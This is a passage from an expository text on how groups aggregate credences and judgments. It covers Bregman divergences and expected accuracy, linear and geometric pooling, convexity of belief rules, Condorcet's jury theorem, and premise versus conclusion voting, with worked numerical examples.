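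Wang and Kim instead use the slope at q only in the direction of p. Take the Kullback–Leibler divergence from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the uniform distribution on the first two worlds. Both points give the third world probability 0, so the steepness there doesn't matter. The slopes for the other two worlds are equal, so the changes of +0.3 and −0.3 in moving from the second point to the first cancel. The tangent is therefore level along this path, and the divergence is the difference in height between the two points, −0.500 − (−0.693) = 0.193, as in the table.

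On their definition, the divergence is finite whenever q gives positive probability to every world that p does. If q excludes a world to which p gives positive probability, they take the limit of the divergences to nearby credences, and this limit may be infinite. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from (0.8, 0.19, 0.01) to the same core is infinite, because the core excludes a world to which that credence gives positive probability.

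Requiring finite values only when q gives every world some probability, and taking limits everywhere else, would have been simpler, but it would have allowed D(t, p) to be infinite at a world to which p gives positive credence. The last term of the identity could then be infinite, and we could not subtract it.

### When the group knows only some of the probabilities

A group may have probabilities for a few propositions but not for every world. Suppose the engineers had reported only their average credences in a crack and a leak, 0.7 and 0.3. Their linear pool fits these figures and gives 0.3 to the world with both. A probability function that treats the crack and the leak as independent also fits them, but gives that world 0.21. Any distance calculated from the two reported figures is the same for both functions, but an expected score might differ.

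To derive a divergence from a score in such a case, Wang and Kim require that any two probability functions that agree on the listed propositions give each candidate the same expected score. Any score that adds up separate contributions from the listed propositions meets this condition, including the summed Brier score. A score that doubled the penalty whenever the wall was both cracked and leaking would not, since its expectation would depend on whether that world had a probability of 0.3 or 0.21. We don't need the condition if we start from a Bregman divergence, because any dependence on other probabilities is confined to E[Φ(t)], which cancels.

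This lets the group choose beliefs without finding out the missing probabilities. By squared distance, the nearest core to 0.7 and 0.3 is again the one that excludes only a leak without a crack, so the engineers suspend judgment on both questions. However, the two reported figures are compatible with a probability of up to 0.3 for the excluded world, so the group would be unwise to announce anything beyond the listed propositions. The verdicts on those propositions are stable, since Wang and Kim show that two cores with the same listed probabilities always give the same verdicts on them.

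### Minimising some distance is easy

Being "distance-minimising" is a very weak condition on a rule. Wang and Kim prove that a rule based on the probabilities of worlds minimises some divergence exactly when it satisfies the suspension principle, which requires that a credence uniform on a set of worlds yield that set as the core. If the rule works from a list of propositions, it must also give the same result for any two credences that agree on the list.

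One half of the proof follows from the fact that a uniform credence is at distance zero from its own core and at a positive distance from every other core. A rule that minimises distance must therefore select the credence's own core.

For the other half, they use the rule's choices to construct a divergence. The distance from a credence to a core is 0 if the credence is uniform on that core. Otherwise it is 1 if the rule selects the core for that credence, and 2 if it doesn't. These numbers satisfy the definition of a divergence, and minimising them returns whatever the rule selects. But they have little to do with how closely a belief resembles a credence. For example, if a rule recommends believing in rain at credences of 0.8 and 0.99, both credences are at distance 1 from that belief.

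Leitgeb's stability rule and the camera shutter rule both satisfy the suspension principle, so each minimises some divergence. But neither maximises expected score, however we assign scores to beliefs. Wang derives this from a convexity condition that every expected-score rule meets. The agreement between resemblance and expected accuracy therefore depends on the divergence having the Bregman form, and minimising some divergence does not by itself guarantee it.

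Some expected-score rules do not minimise any divergence, because their gains and losses violate the suspension principle. This happens, for example, when a group never suspends judgment about a fair coin.

A divergence can select the right beliefs without being Bregman, because only its ranking of the cores matters. Straight-line distance ranks them as squared distance does, so the panel that uses it would choose the same nearest beliefs as the Brier rule. The panel would err only if it then averaged the unsquared distances from the truth and expected that to select the same beliefs.

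### Which score, and whose credence

A group cannot use the equivalence to choose between strictly proper scores. In the table of three worlds, squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence give different cores, and each core is the most accurate in expectation by its own score. Requiring every belief to be more likely than not wouldn't decide between them, since both rules guarantee that. The strong suspension principle favours the Brier rule, but it is a further requirement that the equivalence neither contains nor supports.

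Pettigrew has argued separately that any legitimate measure of inaccuracy must be a Bregman divergence that adds up contributions from single propositions. Both measures meet this condition, and each has defenders. He writes of his theorems matching distances to pooling formulas that "on their own, they support no philosophical conclusion", though they can extend an argument someone already has. The same seems true of Wang and Kim's equivalence. Someone with a good argument that squared distance measures resemblance can extend that argument to defend the Brier rule as a way of pursuing accuracy, but they need that argument first. The agreement between the two aims also doesn't independently confirm the chosen beliefs, because the two calculations differ only by a constant and performing both only checks the group's arithmetic.

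The credence may also be poor. Suppose a group has credences of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in a long series of cases, but the first world is actual in only 20% of them and the second in 80%. Under the Brier rule, the group believes in the first world every time. The squared distance between this belief and its credence is only 0.08, and the group expects an inaccuracy of 0.40, but its average inaccuracy is 1.60. If we apply the identity again with the real frequencies in place of the credence, 0.32 of the 1.60 is uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the frequencies, and 1.28 is the squared distance between the frequencies and the group's belief.

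## Pooling first or averaging the members' own expectations

So far the engineers have pooled their credences before choosing any beliefs. Instead, each engineer could use their own credences to calculate the expected inaccuracy of every belief core, and the group could choose the core with the lowest weighted average. Or each engineer could form plain beliefs alone, and the group could then vote. All three procedures start from the same credences but can lead to different beliefs.

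### Why averaging expectations matches linear pooling

Let I(w, B) be the inaccuracy of core B at world w. Suppose two members have credences P₁ and P₂ and weights a and 1 − a. Under their linear pool, world w contributes this amount to the expected inaccuracy of B:

[aP₁(w) + (1 − a)P₂(w)] · I(w, B) = a · P₁(w)I(w, B) + (1 − a) · P₂(w)I(w, B)

Adding up the contributions of all the worlds gives

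E(B) = aE₁(B) + (1 − a)E₂(B)

where E₁ and E₂ are the members' own expectations and E is the pool's. The same steps work for any number of members. Every core therefore gets the same score from both procedures, so they select the same core. The table shows this for the engineers, using the Brier scores of cores.

| Belief core | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Engineer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
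| A without B | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Both worlds with a crack | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| A without B, and neither | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The three worlds with non-zero credence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All four worlds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The linear pool gives the two worlds with a crack a combined credence of 0.7. Under that credence, the expected score of the group's core is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.80, which is also the average of the members' own expected scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 1.10.

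Wang proves that the two procedures agree for every rule that maximises an expected score, whether or not the score is strictly proper. The weights may change from case to case, as long as both procedures use the same ones. But Pettigrew objects to Moss that averaging expectations already presupposes arithmetic averaging, so the agreement isn't independent evidence for linear pooling.

The members must also share a score. Suppose two people are deciding whether to believe a proposition, and each counts a true belief as a gain of 1. The first has a credence of 0.9 and counts a false belief as a loss of 8, so believing has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The second has a credence of 0.6 and counts a false belief as a loss of 1, so believing has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both favour believing, but if they average their credences to 0.75 and their losses to 4.5, believing has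 an expected value of 0.75 − 1.125 = −0.375, and the group suspends judgment.

### Adding and multiplying distances

When inaccuracy is measured by a Bregman divergence, a core's expected inaccuracy for a member is its divergence from the member's credence plus a constant that is the same for every core. The group can therefore average squared distances instead of expected Brier scores without changing its choice. Other distances can lead to a different choice. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) proposes a rule that picks the consistent set of answers with the smallest total straight-line distance from the members' opinions.

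Suppose we apply this idea to belief cores for three forecasters whose credences in rain are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. The total straight-line distance is 1.41 for believing in rain and 1.84 for suspending judgment, so the group believes in rain. The total squared distance is 1.63 for believing and 1.13 for suspending, so the group suspends judgment, as it would under the Brier rule with a linear pool of 0.67. The two distances always rank the cores in the same order for a single forecaster, but they differ for this group because squaring gives the dissenting forecaster more influence on the total.

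Multiplying is riskier than adding. If the credences are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5, suspending judgment is at distance zero from the third forecaster's credence, so the product of the distances is zero and one undecided forecaster makes the whole group suspend judgment. Multiplying the expected Brier scores instead favors believing in rain, with a product of 0.0004 compared with 0.125 for suspending judgment. The results differ because the constants that drop out of a sum do not drop out of a product. Pettigrew rejects multiplying distances to pool credences because it always makes one member's credences the group's.

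### Letting the members decide before they vote

The table also shows what each engineer would believe alone. Engineer 1 expects the core with both cracked worlds to be the most accurate, and so believes A and suspends judgment on the other two propositions. Engineer 2 expects the core with three worlds to be the most accurate, and so suspends judgment on all three. Engineer 3 believes not-B and suspends judgment on the other two. No answer gets more than one vote, so no majority forms on any of the three questions. But all three engineers believe that there is no leak without a crack, and the group announces only that and what follows from it, as it does after linear pooling.

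In other cases, voting and pooling lead to different beliefs. With two worlds, the Brier rule recommends believing in rain at any credence above 0.75.

| Credences in rain | Members who believe in rain | Result of the vote | Linear pool | Result after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.99 | 1 | No majority | 0.80 | Believe in rain |
| 0.76, 0.76, 0.10 | 2 | Believe in rain | 0.54 | Suspend judgment |

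A vote for rain shows only that a member's credence is above 0.75, whether it is 0.76 or 0.99. Voting therefore doesn't reflect that the third forecaster is nearly certain in the first row, or that the first two are close to the threshold in the second. No later step can recover these differences from the verdicts alone.

Voting can also bring back the discursive dilemma. Suppose each engineer gives 0.9 to a different one of the three live worlds and 0.05 to each of the other two. Under the Brier rule, each believes their favourite world is actual. Two of the three then believe A, two believe "if A then B", and two believe not-B, so the majority views are inconsistent. Linear pooling instead gives each live world 1/3, and the group would suspend judgment on all three questions.

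Ivanovska and Slavkovik define a group's credence in a proposition as the highest number that enough members' credences reach or exceed. They prove that applying a threshold to this number gives the same result as applying the threshold to each member's credence and then counting votes, so the result of the vote depends only on this number. When two votes out of three are enough, the number is the middle credence. The engineers' middle credences are 0.8 in A, 0.7 in "if A then B" and 0.2 in B. No coherent person could hold these credences, because the first two require a credence of at least 0.5 in B.

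Unlike the average, the middle credence can stay the same when a member exaggerates. If Engineer 1 reports 1 instead of 0.9, the middle credence in A is still 0.8, while the average rises from 0.70 to 0.73. A group that suspects its members of exaggerating may therefore prefer the middle credence, even though using it loses some information.

### Geometric pooling breaks the match

As Elkin and Pettigrew emphasise, no way of pooling suits every purpose, and a group may have good reasons to pool geometrically. But it can then adopt beliefs that all its members expect to be less accurate than some alternative. In an example of Wang's, two members have these credences in three worlds:

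| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.5 | 0.335 | 0.165 |
| Member 2 | 0.335 | 0.5 | 0.165 |
| Linear pool | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.165 |
| Geometric pool | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.168 |

Under the Brier rule, both members choose the core with the first two worlds. They expect it to score 0.665, compared with 0.667 for suspending judgment on everything. The linear pool gives the same core, but the geometric pool leads to total suspension.

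With three worlds and credences as evenly spread as these, the rule excludes the third world only if its probability is below 1/6 (about 0.167). Both members give it 0.165. But they disagree about the first two worlds, so the geometric averages for those worlds are lower than the arithmetic ones. Rescaling the geometric averages to add up to 1 then raises the third world's probability to 0.168, which is above 1/6, so the rule doesn't exclude it.

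The members lose very little expected accuracy here, but the example doesn't need to be quite so close to the boundary. If one member's credences are 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15 and the other's are the same with the first two swapped, both expect the two-world core to score 0.65. The geometric pool gives the third world 0.18, so the group again suspends judgment and scores 0.667 for certain.

Under the logarithmic score, geometric pooling can fail more badly. Suppose one member gives 1/2 each to worlds 1 and 2, and another gives 1/2 each to worlds 1 and 3. The geometric pool gives world 1 a credence of 1, because one member gives world 2 a credence of 0 and the other does the same for world 3. The group therefore believes that world 1 is actual. Each member thinks this belief has a 0.5 chance of being false and so expects it to have infinite inaccuracy, whereas total suspension would have an inaccuracy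 of only ln 3.

### Which divergence suits which pool

Wang compares linear and geometric pooling when the group chooses the core nearest to its pooled credence, measuring nearness by squared distance and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The usual direction is from the credence to the core's uniform distribution, and minimising the divergence in that direction gives the logarithmic rule.

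Two of the table's three tests concern unanimity. Under *strong unanimity*, the group never chooses a core if every member ranks some other core above it. Under *weak unanimity*, the group chooses a core if every member ranks it above all others. A "no" means the combination fails the test for at least some groups.

| Pool | Divergence | Matches averaging the members' divergences | Strong unanimity | Weak unanimity |
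|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear | Kullback–Leibler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear | Reversed Kullback–Leibler | No | No | No |
| Geometric | Squared distance | No | No | No |
| Geometric | Kullback–Leibler | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric | Reversed Kullback–Leibler | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Geometric pooling passes the weak test with the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence because the logarithmic rule keeps every world with non-zero credence. If all the members choose the same core, they all give zero credence to the same worlds, and so does their geometric pool.

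The reversed divergence from a core B with k worlds to a credence P is the average, over the worlds in B, of

ln(1/k) − ln P(w)

The group therefore chooses the core that maximizes k times the geometric average of its worlds' probabilities. As with logarithmic scores, the geometric pool's divergence from any core is the weighted average of the members' divergences minus ln c, where c is the rescaling factor. Since ln c is the same for every core, pooling first selects the same core as averaging the members' divergences.

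Linear pooling can overturn unanimous beliefs under this rule. Suppose one member has credences of 0.7, 0.18 and 0.12, and another has 0.18, 0.7 and 0.12. For each member, the set of all three worlds scores 0.74 and the set of the first two scores 0.71, so both suspend judgment on everything. Their linear pool is 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Under the pool, all three worlds score 0.86 and the first two score 0.88, so the group excludes the third world.

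The direction in which divergence is measured also matters when a group pools credences, as it did for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pettigrew proves that if the group minimises the average divergence from its members' credences to its own, it gets the linear pool, whichever additive Bregman divergence it uses.

A group that pools geometrically could use the reversed divergence to keep the match, but it would no longer be minimising expected inaccuracy. The reversed divergence weights worlds by the core's uniform distribution instead of the group's credence, and Wang shows that no way of scoring beliefs would make this rule maximise an expected score. The group could still say that its beliefs resemble its members' credences, but it would need another argument that those beliefs are likely to be accurate.

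A group that keeps the Brier rule must decide whether to follow the pooled credence or the members' own expectations. It has a reason to override those expectations if the pooled credence takes account of evidence that individual members lack. But if the pooled credence only summarises their opinions, it is hard to see why the group should choose beliefs that everyone expects to be less accurate.

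### Convexity

Weak unanimity under linear pooling is closely related to convexity, a condition on rules for binarizing a single credence. A *mixture* of two credences P and Q is αP + (1 − α)Q, for some α between 0 and 1. A rule is *convex* if, whenever P and Q yield the same beliefs, every mixture of them yields those beliefs too. With three worlds, we can draw credences as points in a triangle and mark off the region that leads to each core. Convexity then means that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside that region.

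Wang proves that a rule is convex exactly when combining it with any linear pool satisfies weak unanimity. A linear pool is a mixture of the members' credences, so if the rule is convex and those credences all yield the same core, the pool yields that core as well. Conversely, any mixture of two credences is a linear pool for a group of two people who hold them. If the pool always yields the core that both members' credences yield, the rule is convex.

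Another argument for convexity is based on compromise. Suppose two people hold the same plain beliefs but have different credences, and one moves part of the way towards the other. Their credences are now closer, so it would be strange if their plain beliefs now differed. Wang also suggests that a set of plain beliefs may act like a natural concept that groups similar credences, and some theories of concepts require such groups to be convex. Wang presents these arguments as starting points for further discussion.

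Every rule that maximises an expected score is convex. Suppose core B has a lower expected inaccuracy than core C under both P and Q. Multiplying the first inequality by α, the second by 1 − α, and adding them gives

αE_P(B) + (1 − α)E_Q(B) < αE_P(C) + (1 − α)E_Q(C)

The two sides are the expected inaccuracies of B and C under the mixture, so B still beats C, and the same holds for every other rival. A rule that maximises expected accuracy by a fixed score is therefore convex, and we don't need to assume convexity separately. We can also use the result as a test, since a rule that is not convex cannot maximise expected accuracy by any fixed score.

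### Two rules that fail the test

Leitgeb's stability rule, in the version that picks the strongest stable proposition, fails this test. When no world outside the core is certain to be false, a core is stable if each of its worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside it together. Wang considers two members with these credences:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Core chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
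| Member 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.11 | Worlds 1, 2 and 3 |
| Member 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.11 | Worlds 1, 2 and 3 |
| Equal mixture | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.2 | 0.11 | Worlds 1 and 2 |

Each member's stable core consists of the first three worlds. The first two are not enough, because one of them has a credence of only 0.25 and the worlds outside total 0.31. With the third world included, the lowest credence in the core is 0.2, which is greater than the 0.11 left outside. In the mixture, the first two worlds each have a credence of 0.345, which is greater than 0.31, so they form a stable core on their own. The group therefore believes that the third world is not actual, although neither member believes this and both give that world the same credence as the mixture does.

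Leitgeb's theory could permit any stable core instead of requiring the strongest stable beliefs. The engineers of such a group could then keep the first three worlds, which remain stable in the mixture. Wang proves that any core that is stable for two credences is stable for every mixture of them. However, the mixture may also permit cores that neither credence permitted.

Lin and Kelly's camera shutter rule can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose it keeps every world whose probability is at least 1/1.4 times the highest probability.

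| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Lowest probability kept | Core chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.293 | Worlds 1 and 2 |
| Member 2 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.293 | Worlds 1 and 2 |
| Equal mixture | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.27 | 0.261 | All three worlds |

Both members exclude the third world, but the group does not. Averaging lowers the highest probability from 0.41 to 0.365, which lowers the cut-off enough to include the third world. Wang's thesis prints these cores the other way round, but convexity fails in either case.

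Both rules pass a weaker test, which Wang calls *holistic monotonicity*. If we mix a credence with the uniform distribution on the core it yields, the core should stay the same. This requirement is modest because the credence moves towards the beliefs it already supports. A rule that keeps the smallest set of most probable worlds with a total probability of at least 0.7 can still fail it. Suppose four worlds have probability 0.17 each, a fifth has 0.14, and two more have 0.09 each. The core consists of the first five. An equal mixture with the uniform distribution on those five raises the first four to 0.185 each, or 0.74 in total, so the rule drops the fifth world.

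### Whether unanimous conclusions should bind the group

Defenders of the stability and camera shutter rules can reply that a group need not accept a conclusion just because all its members do, if they reach it from different credences. In the camera shutter example, each member excludes the third world because it is much less likely than the world that member thinks most likely. The members disagree about which world that is, so pooling leaves neither of the first two worlds as likely as its supporters thought it was. The third world is then no longer unlikely enough by comparison to exclude.

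The reply is strongest when the members have different evidence. Suppose two engineers think a dam needs repairs, one because the wall is cracked and the other because the gates are faulty. The first is sure that the gates are sound, and the second is sure that the wall is. If each is well informed only about the part they consider sound, their combined evidence suggests that the dam needs no repairs.

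The valve inspector example shows that unanimous suspension can also be misleading. Under the Brier rule with two worlds, each inspector should suspend judgment at a credence of 0.7, but their combined evidence supports a credence of 0.93, which is high enough for belief. Wang therefore considers the unanimity requirement especially plausible when the members' disagreement does not come from differences in information.

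These cases do not justify the two rules' failures, however. In the dam and valve cases, the group should depart from its members' conclusions because it has more evidence than any of them. In Wang's examples, linear pooling adds no evidence, and the third world's credence stays the same. Defenders of the rules therefore need a reason why excluding that world should depend on how the remaining credence is divided between the others. Leitgeb's theory provides one, since its aim is beliefs that would remain probable as the group learned more, but that aim differs from minimising expected inaccuracy.

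## How often group procedures get the right answer

A group that minimises its expected inaccuracy can still be wrong most of the time, so we need another way to find out how often its procedure is right. The classic result is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability p of being right, which is above 1/2 but below 1, regardless of whether the others are right. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's probability of being right is then greater than p and approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

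With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. This has probability

M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such voters the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 35% of the time, and the majority in a very large group is almost always wrong.

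Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, note that the assumptions can be weakened. Voters may differ in competence if their average is above 1/2, and they may copy opinion leaders to some extent. Suppose two of the three voters each copy the first voter half the time and otherwise judge independently. If everyone's competence is still 0.6, the majority is right 61.2% of the time, so copying removes most of the majority's advantage over a single voter.

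Errors with a common cause reduce a majority's accuracy more in large groups. Suppose that 80% of questions are ordinary, and each voter answers them correctly with probability 0.7. The other 20% are misleading, and each voter answers them correctly with probability 0.2. Each voter's overall competence is 0.6, but a majority of 101 voters is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were independent. Adding voters would not help, because the majority in a large group is almost certain to get the misleading questions wrong.

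The majority can even do worse than a single voter. If voters are right with probability 0.9 on 40% of questions and 0.4 on the rest, each is again right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of a group of 101 is right only about 41% of the time.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

When a question has several parts, the group must also choose what to vote on. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's example, a university department gives a candidate tenure only if the candidate is good enough at both teaching and research. Under *premise voting*, the members vote separately on teaching and research, and the candidate gets tenure if both votes are favourable. Under *conclusion voting*, each member forms a view on both questions but votes only on whether to grant tenure.

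Suppose there are three voters. The candidate has a 1/2 chance of being good enough at teaching and, independently, a 1/2 chance of being good enough at research. Each voter answers each question correctly with the same probability, and all these answers are independent. The table shows how often each procedure makes the right decision about tenure.

| Candidate is good enough at | Chance | Premise voting, competence 0.6 | Conclusion voting, competence 0.6 | Premise voting, competence 0.8 | Conclusion voting, competence 0.8 |
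|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 42.0% | 29.5% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one | 1/2 | 77.2% | 85.5% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 1/4 | 87.6% | 93.1% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Average | | 71.0% | 73.4% | 90.1% | 89.1% |

If a candidate is good enough at both teaching and research and each voter has competence 0.6, premise voting succeeds when a majority is right about each, which has probability 0.648², or 0.420. Under conclusion voting, each voter supports tenure with probability 0.6², or 0.36, and a majority does so with probability 0.295.

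If the candidate is good enough at teaching but not at research, premise voting fails only when the majority is right about teaching and wrong about research, which has probability 0.648 × 0.352, or 0.228. A single voter makes the same mistake with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Each voter is therefore right about the conclusion with probability 0.76, and a majority vote on the conclusion is right 85.5% of the time.

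Conclusion voting is therefore right more often than premise voting when a candidate is unsuitable, and less often when a candidate is suitable. At competence 0.6, its advantage with unsuitable candidates is large enough to make it more accurate overall, but at 0.8 it is not. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion voting tends to do better when the group is small, the voters are not very competent and few candidates are suitable. Premise voting is better in most other cases. With 101 voters of competence 0.6, for example, premise voting is right 98% of the time and conclusion voting only 75%.

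A department that rejected every candidate would also be right 75% of the time, because only a quarter of candidates are good enough at both. With three voters of competence 0.6, both procedures are right less often than that. Rejecting everyone would never find a suitable candidate, but the averages don't reflect this because they treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

### Being right for the right reasons

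A department may correctly reject a candidate for the wrong reason, for example because it judges the teaching poor and the research good when the reverse is true. Under premise voting, the group is right for the right reasons if the majority is right on both questions. At competence 0.6, this happens 42% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the group's decision is right only because its mistakes don't affect the conclusion.

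For conclusion voting, Bovens and Rabinowicz require a majority of voters who are each right on both questions. This happens 30% of the time at competence 0.6 and 70% at competence 0.8, compared with 80% for premise voting at 0.8. Premise voting can never do worse by this standard, because if most voters are right about both questions, then most are right about teaching and most about research. But most voters can be right about each question without most being right about both. With three voters, this happens when only the first two are right about teaching and only the last two are right about research, since just one voter is then right about both.

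Whether this makes premise voting better depends on what the group wants. Some democratic theorists want collective knowledge, which they understand as true belief held for the right reasons. But reliabilists, who define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method, could prefer conclusion voting where it is right more often. A wrong reason can also cause practical problems. Hartmann and Sprenger point out in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (2012) that an unsuitable job applicant may successfully contest a rejection if the committee gives a mistaken reason for it.

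Like the premise-based rules for credences, premise voting is open to manipulation, and its result can depend on which premises the group chooses, including how far back in the argument they lie. Suppose a plan should go ahead if and only if "A or B" and "C or D" are both true. One voter accepts A and C, another accepts B and D, and a third accepts none of the four. A majority rejects each of A, B, C and D, so voting on those four premises stops the plan. If the group votes on the two "or" statements instead, each gets two votes out of three, and the plan goes ahead.

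### Choosing the answers closest to the members' answers

Another approach compares complete sets of answers. Computer scientists developed it to merge databases that contradict each other, and Gabriella Pigozzi applied it to group judgments in 2006. The group looks at every consistent set of answers, counts how many answers each member would have to change to agree with it, and chooses the set with the smallest total. This total is the sum of the Hamming distances between the set and each member's answers.

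*Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) illustrates the rule with a council of seven considering a new harbour. The harbour qualifies for funding only if there is enough demand and it would not badly affect a nearby marine reserve. Three members accept both premises and therefore the harbour. Two accept only the premise about demand, and two accept only the premise about the reserve, so these four reject the harbour. This is another discursive dilemma, since a majority accepts each premise but a majority rejects the conclusion. The table gives the number of answers each member would have to change.

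| Group's answers on demand, reserve and harbour | Each of the three who accept everything | Each of the two who accept only demand | Each of the two who accept only the reserve premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

The first set has the smallest total distance, so the council approves the harbour. Other rules use different distances or combine them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a rule that minimises the largest distance to any one member, and here it ties the first three sets. Miller and Osherson's *Methods for distance-based judgment aggregation* compares four methods that use distances between sets of answers and generalise procedures such as premise voting.

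These rules minimise distance from what the members think, whereas the engineers' expected Hamming distance was an estimate of distance from the truth. But under some assumptions, the answers closest to what the members think are also most likely to be true.

Suppose n members answer m independent questions, and each answer is independently right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. Take a possible set of true answers, and let D be its total distance from the members' answers. If it were the true set, D of the members' answers would be wrong and the other mn − D would be right. The probability of getting exactly these answers would therefore be

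p^(mn − D) · (1 − p)^D

Each additional disagreement multiplies this probability by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1. The set with the smallest total distance therefore makes the members' answers most probable. Statisticians call this set the *maximum-likelihood* estimate. If all the sets were equally probable before anyone answered, it is also the most probable set afterwards. If p were below 1/2, the most probable set would be the one farthest from the members' answers.

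In the harbour example, this reasoning applies to the premises but not to the conclusion. Once we know what a member thinks about demand and the reserve, their answer about the harbour adds no evidence. Pigozzi's rule still counts that answer, so it gives some mistakes extra weight. If we measure distance only on the premises, the closest set follows the majority on each premise, which is premise voting.

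The most probable set of answers can still imply a conclusion that is more likely false than true. Suppose the council members have competence 0.55 and each premise had a probability of 1/2 before the vote. Five "yes" votes out of seven on each premise raise its probability to 0.646. "Yes" to both is the most probable pair of answers, with a probability of 0.42, but there is a 0.58 chance that at least one premise is false and the harbour shouldn't get funding. So a council that cares only about the funding decision should reject the harbour, while one that wants the best chance of getting every answer right should approve it.

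### How competent the members need to be

Hartmann and colleagues study a family of rules that differ in how much weight, t, they give to the conclusion compared with a premise. If t is 0, the rule is premise voting, and if t is 1, it is Pigozzi's rule. As t grows without limit, the rule becomes conclusion voting. The group accepts the conclusion only if, for each premise,

(yes votes − no votes on the premise) + t · (yes votes − no votes on the conclusion) > 0

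For the harbour, this is 3 − t, because each premise passes by five votes to two and the conclusion loses by four votes to three. The council approves the harbour if t is below 3.

The inequality also determines how competent the members of a large group must be. Suppose there are two premises and both are true. In a large group, a proportion p of the members accepts each premise and a proportion p² accepts the conclusion. The group therefore reaches the right conclusion if

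(2p − 1) + t(2p² − 1) > 0

p must be above 0.5 for premise voting, 0.618 for Pigozzi's rule, and 0.707 for conclusion voting. Below its threshold, a rule almost always rejects the conclusion in a large group, even when the conclusion is true. If each premise is true half of the time, such a rule is right in only 75% of cases, however many people vote.

Small groups can reverse this ranking, as the three voters on tenure did, but Hartmann and colleagues find that premise voting usually does well. They also consider a group of 11 with competence 0.7, where each premise has a 0.7 chance of being true. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong rejection earns 0, and a wrong acceptance loses half a point or a full point. Giving the conclusion little weight is still best. The advantage can disappear when the premises are correlated and the members are less competent. For a group of seven with competence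 0.6, they recommend giving the conclusion about as much weight as a premise.

They also compare these rules with an ideal outsider who knows the members' competence and how likely the premises were to begin with. With 11 members and premises that are each true 70% of the time, premise voting does almost as well as this outsider. But the conclusion is then true 49% of the time, so ignoring its prior probability makes little difference. It makes more difference with the three voters of competence 0.6. An ideal outsider would grant tenure only if all three voted "yes" on both questions and would be right 75.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for premise voting.

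Hartmann and colleagues conclude that an outsider unsure of a committee's competence should overestimate it rather than underestimate it, but this advice needs qualifying. Suppose the committee has 11 members and each premise is true half the time. If the members' competence is 0.55, premise voting is right 70% of the time. An outsider who thought them no better than a coin toss would ignore their votes, always reject the conclusion and be right 75% of the time. If their competence is 2/3, premise voting is right 89% of the time, and ignoring them is a serious mistake. The worst results come from estimating their competence at well below 1/2, because the outsider then treats each vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

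### The best rule for getting everything right

Hartmann and Sprenger compare rules by how often they get every answer right. They consider only *unbiased* rules, which treat "yes" and "no" the same way on every premise. If every member reversed their answer on a premise, the group's answer would reverse too. They prove that premise voting is the best unbiased rule for a group of any odd size, assuming that members judge independently and have the same competence, above 1/2.

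The proof combines the maximum-likelihood argument with a symmetry. An unbiased rule has the same chance of success whichever set of answers is true, so its success rate doesn't depend on how probable the sets were beforehand. We can therefore treat the sets as equally probable. No rule can then succeed more often than one that chooses the set the votes make most probable, and premise voting does this.

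Premise voting may be only slightly more accurate than its main rival, which chooses the complete set of answers that the most members gave. For three voters with competence 0.6 and two premises, the rival gets both premises right 39% of the time if the first voter's answers break three-way ties, compared with 42% for premise voting. Hartmann and Sprenger object that Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006) made the rival look worse by counting every case without an absolute majority as a failure. That reduces its success rate to 30%, so most of the apparent gap comes from the treatment of ties.

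Hartmann and Sprenger also concede that premise voting may be hard to use in public, since a council may be reluctant to split a motion into parts or to adopt a position that few of its members hold. The theorem covers only unbiased rules, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that conclusion voting, which favours rejection, sometimes makes the right decision more often than premise voting does.

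### Weighting voters by their competence

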